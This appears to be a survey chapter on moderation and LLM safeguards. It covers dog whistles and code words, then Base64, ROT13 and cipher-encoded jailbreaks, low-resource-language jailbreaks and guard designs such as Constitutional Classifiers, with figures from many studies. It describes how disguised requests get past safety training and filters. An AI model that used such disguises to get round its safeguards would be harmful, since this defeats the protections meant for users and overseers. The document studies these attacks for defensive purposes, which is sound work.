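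Dog whistles are harder to judge than drug slang, because the hidden meaning is often an attitude rather than a thing. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) made the task easier by giving GPT-4 a dog whistle, its hidden meaning and ten sentences containing the term, then asking which sentences used the hidden meaning. They did this three times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. On a small test set, about 96% of the sentences GPT-4 picked did use the hidden meaning.

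They then applied the method to more than 100,000 Reddit comments and excerpts from speeches in the US Congress, and obtained 16,550 examples. When they checked 400 of these by hand, precision was 85%. It rose to 89% when they also counted as correct sentences in which the word had a hidden meaning missing from the glossary. Most of the remaining errors were passages that mentioned the hidden meaning without endorsing it, such as a 2001 speech in which Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared a war against Islam. A filter that deleted such passages would block people who criticise coded language as well as those who use it.

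Kruk and colleagues recruited 62 crowdworkers to look for dog whistles in 100 sentences, half of which contained one. The workers were right 67% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 85% of the time without seeing any examples. Crowdworkers are a weak comparison, because writers choose dog whistles that ordinary readers won't notice, and specialists would presumably do better. But a platform whose moderators have no training in the subject shouldn't assume they will correct the model's mistakes.

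### Finding terms that nobody has listed

A glossary can't include code words that are too new, but a filter may still recognise a post that uses one from its context. To test this, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same slang words innocently. They replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon, a code no model could have seen before. On average, the four models tested still caught 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of their flags were correct.

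The 98% figure depends on half of the tweets being about opioids. The models' average scores imply that they wrongly flagged about 2% of the innocent tweets. If 50 of 10,000 posts were coded, the same error rates would produce about 29 correct flags and 200 wrong ones. But many of the wrongly flagged posts would contain the same strange word, and a person could tell whether it was a code by reading a few of them.

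Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for examples of dog whistles. Over many requests, it produced 45% of the terms in their glossary, including 69% of those that politicians use in speeches but only 13% of those that began online. When the researchers named a term and simply asked what it meant, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. This rose to 54% when the question defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant.

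Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) set a harder and more realistic test in *Making FETCH! Happen*. They gave each program a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how many of the others it could find. In the largest collection, of 7 million tweets, methods based on masked language models, including Zhu and colleagues', found at most 2.2% of the remaining terms, and more than 99% of their suggestions were wrong. Zhu and colleagues' method can propose only single words, so it could not suggest "dual citizens", an antisemitic phrase that questions the loyalty of American Jews.

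Their own program first finds posts that resemble those containing known dog whistles, then asks a language model to list any dog whistles in them. With a small version of Meta's Llama model, it found 60% of the missing terms, but only 0.94% of its suggestions were right, so a moderator would have to read more than a hundred to find one real dog whistle. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because a real dog whistle that wasn't in the glossary counted as an error. Larger models would probably do better.

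The programs mostly found older, well-known terms, which limits their use for discovering new code words. None of them found any of the coded emojis. They also had trouble with "jogger", which became a racist code word after white men shot Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, while he was out running in 2020.

### Words that sound alike in Chinese

In Chinese, the distinction between a misspelling and a code word is blurred. A writer can replace a character with another that sounds the same, and because the substitute is a real character with its own meaning, a spelling check won't detect the change.

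Such substitutions may matter less than slang, which was far more common in the Weibo posts described in the previous section. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test built from Chinese posts that had got past moderation, also includes homophones among its disguises but doesn't report separate results for them.

A filter could combine the techniques already described by converting the text to Pinyin to find words the writer might have meant, then using a masked language model to calculate which fits the sentence best. If a forbidden word fits much better than the written one, the filter could flag the post for review. This should work better for long posts than for short comments, where several homophones may fit equally well.

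### How many code words can a reader take?

The COVID-19 experiment by Fillies and colleagues measured, on the same scale, how well code words help a message get past a filter and how many readers no longer understand it. GPT-4o recognised all twenty original sentences, each 10 to 15 words long, as misinformation. It then identified the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its decision. A researcher altered these words one at a time, starting with the most influential, to produce versions with roughly 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the sentence changed.

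The researcher used seven strategies: code words, paraphrases, emojis, abbreviations, respelling by sound, and two kinds of altered spelling. Applying each strategy to twenty sentences at five levels produced 700 items. Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then acted as filters, deciding whether each item contained misinformation, and as readers, trying to restore the original words. A restoration counted as correct if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

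Fillies and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the results for each strategy. Each curve has two parameters, the level at which it reaches 50% and its steepness there. For GPT-4o-mini and code words these were 2.71 and 1.48, so the fitted share of statements that pass with *x* code words is 1/(1 + e^(−1.48(*x* − 2.71))). That gives 7% for one code word, 26% for two, 61% for three and 87% for four.

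An appendix to the paper gives 3.70 instead of 2.71 for the same model, but 2.71 fits better with the paper's statement that 80% passed with four code words. The other six models reached the halfway point at 1.7 to 2.7 code words.

The paper's main concept is the "majority understandable modulation" threshold, the amount of alteration beyond which most of the audience can no longer follow most of what a writer means. A writer who wants to reach many people has to stay below it. The paper also uses the term for the point at which most models stop detecting the misinformation. This can be confusing, because the two points are far apart in a good disguise.

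Code words made statements hard for the models to understand before they hid the misinformation. GPT-4o-mini's understanding fell below half at 0.85 code words, long before the 2.7 needed to evade its detection. All seven models showed the same pattern, with understanding falling below half at between 0.5 and 1.2 code words. When spelling was altered instead, models could usually restore the words, but they could also usually still recognise the misinformation. GPT-4o-mini flagged over 80% of the statements even with five altered words.

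People use code words all the time, though the words would be nearly useless if these results held for human readers, because anything that got past the filter would also baffle the audience. The experiment had no human readers, which partly explains the discrepancy. Its test for understanding was also stricter than ordinary reading, because it required the exact words. Someone who reads that masks keep "breeze" from reaching the brain will understand the claim without knowing whether the writer meant "oxygen" or "air".

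The test for detection was also unusual. A model that says a statement contains misinformation may have noticed only that the statement is false, without working out what the code words meant. The topic makes this more likely, since most models have seen a lot of text about false claims that masks are dangerous. A model couldn't detect a hidden offer to sell something this way, because the offer contains no false claim. The experiment covered only COVID-19 misinformation, so it can't show whether 2.7 is close to the right number for drug sales, insults or political speech.

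The most important limitation is that a researcher invented the substitutions. No community had ever used them, so the models had not seen them before. The results are therefore best read as an estimate of how well code words work on people who don't know them.

### How shared knowledge moves the threshold

Fillies and colleagues argue that the threshold depends on what the writer and readers already have in common. The table shows how much difference this could make. The shares that pass come from the curve for GPT-4o-mini, and the 40% is how often the same model correctly recovered a single code word. The other figures for readers are invented. The share of messages that both pass and are understood is the share that passes multiplied by the share that readers understand.

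| Code words | Passes the filter | Strangers understand | Passes and strangers understand | Insiders understand | Passes and insiders understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 40% | 3% | 95% | 7% |
| 2 | 26% | 15% | 4% | 90% | 23% |
| 3 | 61% | 5% | 3% | 85% | 52% |
| 4 | 87% | 2% | 2% | 80% | 70% |

When a writer uses code words with strangers, at most about one message in twenty-five both passes the filter and is understood. Against the same filter, messages with four code words succeed 70% of the time if the readers are insiders. Each further code word also leaves fewer ordinary words for the filter to assess.

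A dozen friends can agree on a code word in private, but one meant for a hundred thousand strangers has to be explained in public or be easy to guess from the posts that use it. Moderators and anyone collecting text to train a model can then learn it in the same way. Each new post also gives a program like the one by Zhu and colleagues another sentence in which the word appears where a forbidden one would fit.

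GPT-3's results fit this account, since it identified far more of the dog whistles from political speeches, which journalists and academics have discussed for decades, than of those from online groups. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that it may simply have memorised articles that exposed them. For a filter, it makes little difference whether the model learned a code from the people who use it or from their critics. However, the training data won't include codes that appeared after it was collected. Adding glossary entries for these codes to the model's instructions is a quick way to cover them.

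Publicity can also change who uses a term. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed serious crimes while on leave from prison. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that mentions of Horton in Congress came from extremely conservative speakers in 1988, but soon came from more liberal ones after critics exposed the advertisement as racist. In the following years, a filter built in 1988 to flag his name would probably have flagged people who were condemning the advertisement.

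### Code words that are also ordinary words

Most entries in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary have a harmless meaning that may well be more common than the hidden one. "Bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" are antisemitic code words in some posts, but most people who use them are writing about finance. A few terms, such as "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person, come from the groups they are used against. A filter that blocked "goy" would mostly block posts by Jewish users in some communities and by antisemites in others.

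The glossary is therefore more useful for choosing which posts to examine than for deciding what to block. Carpenter and colleagues' sample contained about 100 million tweets, far too many to send to a large language model at a reasonable price. Searching for "smack" reduced them to 5,895, and GPT-5 reduced those to 30, which a person could read in a few minutes. The 93 tweets that GPT-5 marked "unsure" are also worth reading, since one of them did concern opioids.

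This arrangement finds only words already in the glossary, so somebody also has to look for new ones. A program like Sasse and colleagues' can run weekly on a sample of posts and suggest new terms. It makes more than a hundred wrong suggestions for every right one, so its output should never go straight into a block list. Reports from users, and comments in which people explain a code to newcomers, are probably better sources.

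More context does not always help. When Song and colleagues gave their program up to three sentences on either side of the one it was classifying, its precision improved but its recall fell considerably, because the automatically labelled training examples became less reliable. A language model that needs no such training may benefit more from having the whole conversation, the name of the forum or the writer's other posts, although collecting these takes more computing and intrudes further on privacy.

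Some posts remain ambiguous even to a skilled reader. Song and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether Vyvanse, a prescription stimulant, will sabotage their progress in the gym. The writer may have a prescription or may be misusing the drug, and reading the post more closely will not settle which. A site's owner therefore has to decide in advance whether to allow such posts.

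## Handling encodings and ciphers that a language model can read

Encodings such as Base64 can hide a request to a language model from the filter that screens it, but they are of little use to bullies and spammers, whose readers couldn't decode them.

### Two ways to write "hello"

A cipher rewrites a text to conceal it. ROT13, one of the simplest, replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". Applying it again restores the original. An encoding rewrites a text by a public standard, usually for a technical reason. Base64, for example, lets images and other data pass through systems built for text. A computer stores "hello" as 40 ones and zeros. Base64 splits these into groups of six, pads the last group with two zeros, and replaces each group with a character from a table of 64. It then adds an equals sign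 to the seven characters to bring the length to a multiple of four, which gives "aGVsbG8=".

A keyword filter could catch ROT13 by listing "vqvbg" next to "idiot", since each letter always has the same substitute. Base64 is harder to list because it encodes text six bits at a time, and a group of six can span two letters, so a word's encoding depends on where it starts in the text. On its own, "idiot" becomes "aWRpb3Q=", but "You idiot" becomes "WW91IGlkaW90", which doesn't contain that string. Decoding the text is easier than listing every encoded version of each word.

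| Reader | "hello" | "uryyb" (ROT13) | "aGVsbG8=" (Base64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | With pencil and paper | Hardly ever without a computer |
| A keyword filter | If the word is on its list | Only if someone lists the altered word or adds a decoder | Only with a decoder |
| A small guard model | Yes | Probably not | Unreliably |
| A large language model | Yes | Usually | Usually |

The table describes texts in general. "Hello" would be a poor test of Base64 decoding, because even a small model may have been trained on many programming tutorials that contain "aGVsbG8=". *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of many guard models, couldn't decode Base64 either. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-4o made no errors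 when asked to encode a piece of text in either format.

### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation of why a model might answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English. A language model first learns from a very large and varied collection of text, which includes some Base64. Its developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller collection that probably contains no text of that kind. The model can therefore follow an encoded request but has never learned to refuse one. This is an example of mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover.

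Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. They read every reply and marked it as an answer, a refusal or unclear. The three models answered at most 3% of the requests when they were written in plain English.

| Model and disguise | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
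| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, looks the safest here only because it couldn't read Base64. It also failed on a harmless request in Base64. Better decoding ability can therefore make a model more vulnerable to harmful encoded requests if its safety training doesn't keep up.

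GPT-4 still refused two-thirds of the Base64 requests, so its safety training partly carried over. Wei and colleagues had no access to either company's training data, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. They also didn't check whether the answers were correct, which matters a great deal.

### What models can read now

In 2023 Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 couldn't do reliably. The guess was too cautious, since GPT-4o could already write ROT13.

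Models released at about the same time can differ widely in how well they decode ciphers. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode harmless texts and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts letters along the alphabet as ROT13 does, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99, GPT-4o 0.96, GPT-4o-mini 0.66, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. No model scored above 0.12 on the harder ciphers. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models can decode only the methods that are common in their training text.

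The Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Developers should assume that the stronger models released since then can read at least as much as Opus 4.5.

Small models may be safe from encoded requests because they can't read them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. Requests encoded in Base64 or ROT13 succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, while requests with the vowels removed, which leaves English fairly readable, succeeded up to 9% of the time.

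Even these low figures depend on the definition of success. That test gives Base64 an attack success rate of 1.5% against the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that about 21% of the same model's replies to Base64 requests scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale. The two tests may also have used different requests.

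*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that requests disguised with ciphers, unusual characters or foreign languages had some success against all seven models it tested, while the same kinds of request in plain form got nothing harmful out of four of them. The larger models tended to be harder to fool, but with only seven models this could have been chance. When replies were graded by fixed rules, the attack success rates against two versions of Llama were 17% and 41%, but the gap disappeared when the grader judged the content of the replies.

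### Decoding before classifying

An ordinary program can decode Base64 or ROT13 exactly and almost instantly, then pass the result to the classifier. As with spelling repair, the filter should score both the original and the decoded copy. Some ordinary strings, such as product codes, are also valid Base64 and decode to gibberish, so it makes sense to discard any result that isn't readable text.

A decoder only works on the encodings its programmer thought of. *The Framing Gap* measured this with attacks that tried to trick a software agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) into leaking a secret. With no guard, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 57% of trials. A guard that searched outgoing text for the secret as written reduced this only to 50%. A guard that also decoded Base64 and two other formats stopped every leak in the formats it covered. When tested on three formats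 it didn't cover, it let through a third of the attempts, including every one in ROT13.

A programmer could add ROT13 decoding to the guard in a few minutes, but attackers could always switch to another format. A developer could instead ask a language model to work out what any strange-looking text means. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Blind, Not Weak* with two models that accept images as well as text. The protected model restated each request in plain language, and a guard model then classified the restatement. They used eleven disguises, six of which put the request inside an image, and counted a harmful request as successful if it was answered under any of them.

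For one of the two models, 89% of the requests succeeded without a guard and 66% with the best guard. With the restatement step added, the best result was 68%. Restatement stopped most individual disguises, but an attacker needs only one that works. Restatement also lost information. In the image tests, a direct transcription kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, while the decoded version kept only 40%.

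When guards checked the text both before and after decoding, the lowest success rate was 43%, but most of the guards refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests. No arrangement achieved a success rate of 40% or lower with fewer than 70% of harmless requests refused. The harmless requests came from a collection designed to look suspicious, and the two models refused 26% and 60% of them even without a guard, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Both models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters), and a larger one would presumably decode more accurately.

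These results favour using exact decoders wherever they exist, and having a model restate only the few requests that look encoded but that no decoder can handle. The guard should treat the restatement as extra evidence and still check the original request.

### Declining unreadable text

A filter can also refuse anything it can't read. This takes little computation and works on encodings nobody anticipated. But *AttackEval* (2026) points out that people have good reasons to send encoded text to a language model, such as decoding a reply from a web service, and that flagging all of it would produce many false positives.

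Maskey and colleagues tested one such defence, a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Without the filter, GPT-4o exactly decoded 90% of harmless texts and 76% of harmful instructions in the Caesar cipher. With it, the figures fell to 10% and 6%, so the filter blocked nearly all Caesar-cipher text, whether or not it was harmful. It had almost no effect on Morse code, presumably because long runs of dots and dashes are quite predictable.

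How much refusing encoded text inconveniences users depends on what the service is for. A restaurant's booking assistant could decline all of it and hardly any customer would notice, but a programming assistant that did so would infuriate programmers, who handle Base64 every day. A reasonable compromise is to ask the user to resend the message in plain language, though this doesn't help someone whose question is about the encoding itself. A perplexity filter could also misclassify a language as a cipher if its model was trained on little text in that language.

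### Checking the reply

A guard that can't read an encoded request may still recognise a harmful reply, which is often in plain language.

Maskey and colleagues tested Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, both before and after GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o to decode harmful instructions written in four ciphers. It decoded 42% exactly right without a guard, 41% with Llama Guard placed before it, and 5% with Llama Guard placed after it. Its success with harmless texts stayed at about 48% in all three cases.

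Maskey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that checking replies causes too many refusals. GPT-4o's task was only to decode each text, and they regard decoding a harmful question as harmless in itself. A moderator who needs to read a coded threat would agree. But losing the ability to decode harmful texts matters fairly little for a service mainly concerned with dangerous instructions.

A reply can also be encoded, or use harmless-looking words whose meaning is clear only from the request. It helps to judge the reply together with the request, as Cunningham and colleagues do. In their tests, this halved the rate at which paid testers found serious failures, but it used 50% more computing than separate guards for requests and replies.

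Chatbots display a reply as they write it, so a guard that waits for the end may be too late. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a guard that updates its score after every token and can stop the reply partway. During testing, a programming mistake let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard flagged a reply, which made one tester seem to have beaten the whole system. Developers should test the connection between the guard and the model as well as the guard itself.

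### A guard as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a safeguard can't flag a harmful request that it can't decode.

According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced*, Fairoze and colleagues started from a proof that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. They then built prompts that a limited filter couldn't decipher but the model could. The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a fast filter will fail on the encodings people actually send.

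*Unread or Unenforced* examines why guards miss encoded requests. A guard may not understand the request, or it may understand it and still label it safe. The first failure calls for a more capable guard or a decoder, while more safety training might help with the second. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so a developer could spend months fixing the wrong one.

To tell them apart, Zhang, Feng and colleagues used a probe, a simple calculation that detects a pattern in a model's internal numbers as it processes text. They fitted the probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain English, then applied it to the same requests in encoded form. If the probe still worked, the guard had presumably recovered some of the meaning. They tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 19 disguises.

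At first the probe seemed to work on 17 disguises for one guard and 12 for the other. But the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and encoding preserved the difference, so the probe could score well without detecting meaning. After a correction for length, it seemed to work on only 6 and 7, and further checks removed more. For the real ciphers, the probe couldn't show whether the guards had extracted any meaning. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in those ciphers.

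The guards most clearly let through requests they could read when invisible characters were placed between the letters. One guard did this with 8 of 100 harmful requests and the other with 7. A program that strips those characters would fix the problem without retraining. The guards hardly ever blocked a text just because it was encoded, so a developer who wants that behaviour has to add it.

Using a guard as large as the protected model would roughly double the computation for each request. Anthropic did this in an early prototype, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its later guards were smaller. When the company tested guards of five sizes, the larger ones caught more at the same false positive rate.

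A probe on the protected model itself may be a more efficient way to close the gap. If the large model has decoded a request in order to answer it, the numbers it has already computed should contain some trace of the meaning, which a probe can use with almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small guard. Their probe caught nearly as many jailbreaks as a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes.

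### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers can also train a guard on disguised examples, as they do with misspellings. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case. Their "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model uses this list to write thousands of example requests and replies. The developers then translate, paraphrase or otherwise disguise the examples and keep the original labels. They can generate new examples when the rules change.

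Harmless encoded examples matter as much as harmful ones in a guard model's training data, because if every encoded example were harmful, the guard could learn to block all encoded text.

Anthropic invited 405 testers to break the early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that would work on nearly all of ten dangerous questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for a commercial product.

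An improved version of the classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. Anthropic tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods not in their training examples. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and under 5% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by the 0.38 percentage points mentioned earlier. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

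Training the guard on more kinds of transformation generally helped, even against methods it had not seen. This is more encouraging than the misspelling experiments, where retrained classifiers often failed on new kinds of alteration. Anthropic's guards are language models, which probably helps them learn the general idea that a disguised request keeps its meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They counted a failure as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

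| Design | Computing, relative to the first row | Serious failures found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for request and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard that judges both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small guard, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and guard combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

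Much of the saving comes from the two-stage screening described earlier, because the probe in the final design passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard. Some also came from newer models and better engineering.

There is weaker evidence that the final design is also the hardest to jailbreak. At the failure rate in the first row, testers would have found about four serious failures in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but a gap that small could be due to chance. The testers also used every trick they could think of, including encodings, so the table measures resistance to jailbreaks in general.

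These figures come from particular tests and will not hold indefinitely. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated attack got past deployed versions of the classifiers with most of 25 test questions. The attack left the questions themselves in plain language, so a guard trained on every known encoding might not have stopped it.

### Does the disguise spoil the answer?

A model that uses effort to decode a question may answer it less accurately. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this loss the jailbreak tax and define it as the normal accuracy minus the accuracy under the jailbreak, divided by the normal accuracy. They count only the questions that the model doesn't refuse. By the same formula, the tax was 34% and 56% for the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4.

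It is difficult to measure how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers to truly dangerous questions, because few people can judge the answers and nobody should publish them. Nikolić and colleagues instead trained or instructed models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then applied eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. One jailbreak cut accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Others barely reduced accuracy. A jailbreak's success at avoiding refusals did not predict the quality of the answers.

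The tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion, which suggested that it wouldn't shrink as models improved. A year later, Zhu and colleagues found that it was smaller for more capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five sets of mostly biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost only 7.7%.

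The two studies used mostly different jailbreaks, which may explain much of the disagreement. None of the eight methods in the earlier study was a cipher. The most damaging ones had another language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and if rewriting garbles a mathematics problem, a model that reads better may still be unable to restore it. A cipher preserves every letter, so a model that decodes it perfectly has the whole question. Zhu and colleagues found that how well the models decoded the text was closely related to how accurately they answered.

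They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would, so the measured tax is smaller than it would be for someone who asked once. They used only Claude models, and asked harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

Models still lose some performance even when they decode the text correctly. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested memory. Zhu and colleagues cite Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), who found that models struggle to reason in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. A model that decodes the question and then reasons in plain language avoids this difficulty.

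Small losses compound over a long task. If a model normally gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task correctly 35% of the time. A relative loss of 7.7% lowers the chance of success to 83% for each step and about 16% for the task. A loss of 33.1% lowers the chance for the task to 0.6%. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues did find a larger loss, averaging 40%, when a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training had to carry out a task instead of answering a question.

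If the person asking lacks expertise, they may not be able to tell which steps are wrong, which gives defenders some protection. But this protection is shrinking, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of the most advanced models stop relying on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

Disguises meant for people involve a similar trade-off, because code words that hide a message from a filter also hide it from strangers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the ciphers that most often got past the classifiers reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, and many simpler ones hardly ever got past. A model's ability to read ciphers can jump with a single release, whereas people's ability to read leetspeak has probably changed little since the 1980s.

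A developer can measure how well a model reads each encoding by encoding a few hundred harmless questions with known answers, then comparing the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the plain versions. If a new model can answer questions in an encoding that its predecessor couldn't handle, the developer needs to test the guard on that encoding before releasing the model.

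## Covering languages the safeguards were hardly trained on

A filter built mainly on English may assess a Zulu sentence no better than it would assess a cipher, even though Zulu speakers can read the sentence easily. Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning that little text is available for training models on it. Researchers often count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

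### Facebook in Myanmar

Social media platforms ran into this problem well before chatbots did. Before and during the Myanmar army's 2017 atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, people spread anti-Rohingya hatred on Facebook in ordinary Burmese, with little need to disguise it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. Before that, most of the people reviewing Burmese posts spoke English.

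Software didn't make up for the shortage. Most people in Myanmar typed with Zawgyi, which assigns codes to Burmese characters differently from Unicode, so the same word could reach a filter as two different sequences of codes. Facebook acknowledged in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) that this made automatic detection harder. An ordinary Burmese sentence could therefore be as hard for a filter to match as text with lookalike letters, even though the writer wasn't trying to disguise it.

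Translation was unreliable too. Reuters found a Burmese post calling for the killing of everyone in a minority group. Facebook's translation feature translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", which an English filter would let through.

Facebook admitted that it had not done enough before 2018. It hired 99 native speakers as reviewers and improved its automatic detection. Facebook itself found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, and 63% in the third quarter of 2018. These percentages cover only the posts Facebook acted on, so they don't show how many it missed.

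Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) gives some idea of how much hate speech now stays on Facebook. The group found 232 hateful posts and watched each for a month, during which 57% disappeared. It then reported the remaining 100. Facebook removed three after the reports and 13 more after appeals, leaving 36% of the original posts online. The group couldn't tell whether Facebook or the writers had removed the posts that disappeared during the first month, and its sample wasn't representative.

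Only about 1% of the posts openly incited imminent violence, while three-quarters mocked or insulted a group's identity. Detecting such posts requires considerable knowledge of Myanmar as well as a good command of Burmese. Facebook had also reduced proactive moderation worldwide, which may be why some of the posts stayed up.

### Two experiments from 2023

The same weakness could also let people jailbreak chatbots, because anyone can put an English request through a translation service. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. They then translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand.

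| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

In the other eight languages, all of which have more text available, GPT-4 answered fewer than 14% of the instructions.

The paper's best-known figure is 79%, the share of instructions that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Much of the increase over the 53% for Zulu alone comes from having four attempts. If success in each language had been independent of the others, the combined figure would have been 84%.

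GPT-4 refused hardly any of the Hmong instructions, but it often failed to understand them. Some of its unclear replies to instructions in low-resource languages only identified the language or translated the instruction. Others misinterpreted the request, for example by treating a computer script as a theatre script. Yong and colleagues attribute their results to mismatched generalisation, as Wei and colleagues did for Base64.

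Base64 attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on the version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues tested, compared with 34% in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The gap may reflect the different requests the two teams used, but OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 against Base64 attacks between the two experiments. If so, training against one kind of unfamiliar text did little to protect the model against requests in Zulu.

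For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. They sent each request on its own, as someone simply using their own language might, and again with an English jailbreak prompt added. The table gives the share of unsafe replies. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, and a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%.

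| Model and request | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, request alone | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4, request alone | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak prompt added | 72.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, jailbreak prompt added | 28.3% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 44.8% |

Without the jailbreak prompt, the risk was higher in languages with less available text. Adding the prompt raised the rates so much that the choice among the nine languages made little difference.

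The averages hide large differences between languages. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies to 7.9% of the Swahili requests, the same share as for Vietnamese, a high-resource language. For Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, the share was 28.3%. A builder therefore has to test each language, because neither the number of speakers nor the amount of text on the web reliably predicts how well the safeguards work.

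### Does translation still work?

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models with requests translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become largely ineffective, and contrast their Swahili results with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023.

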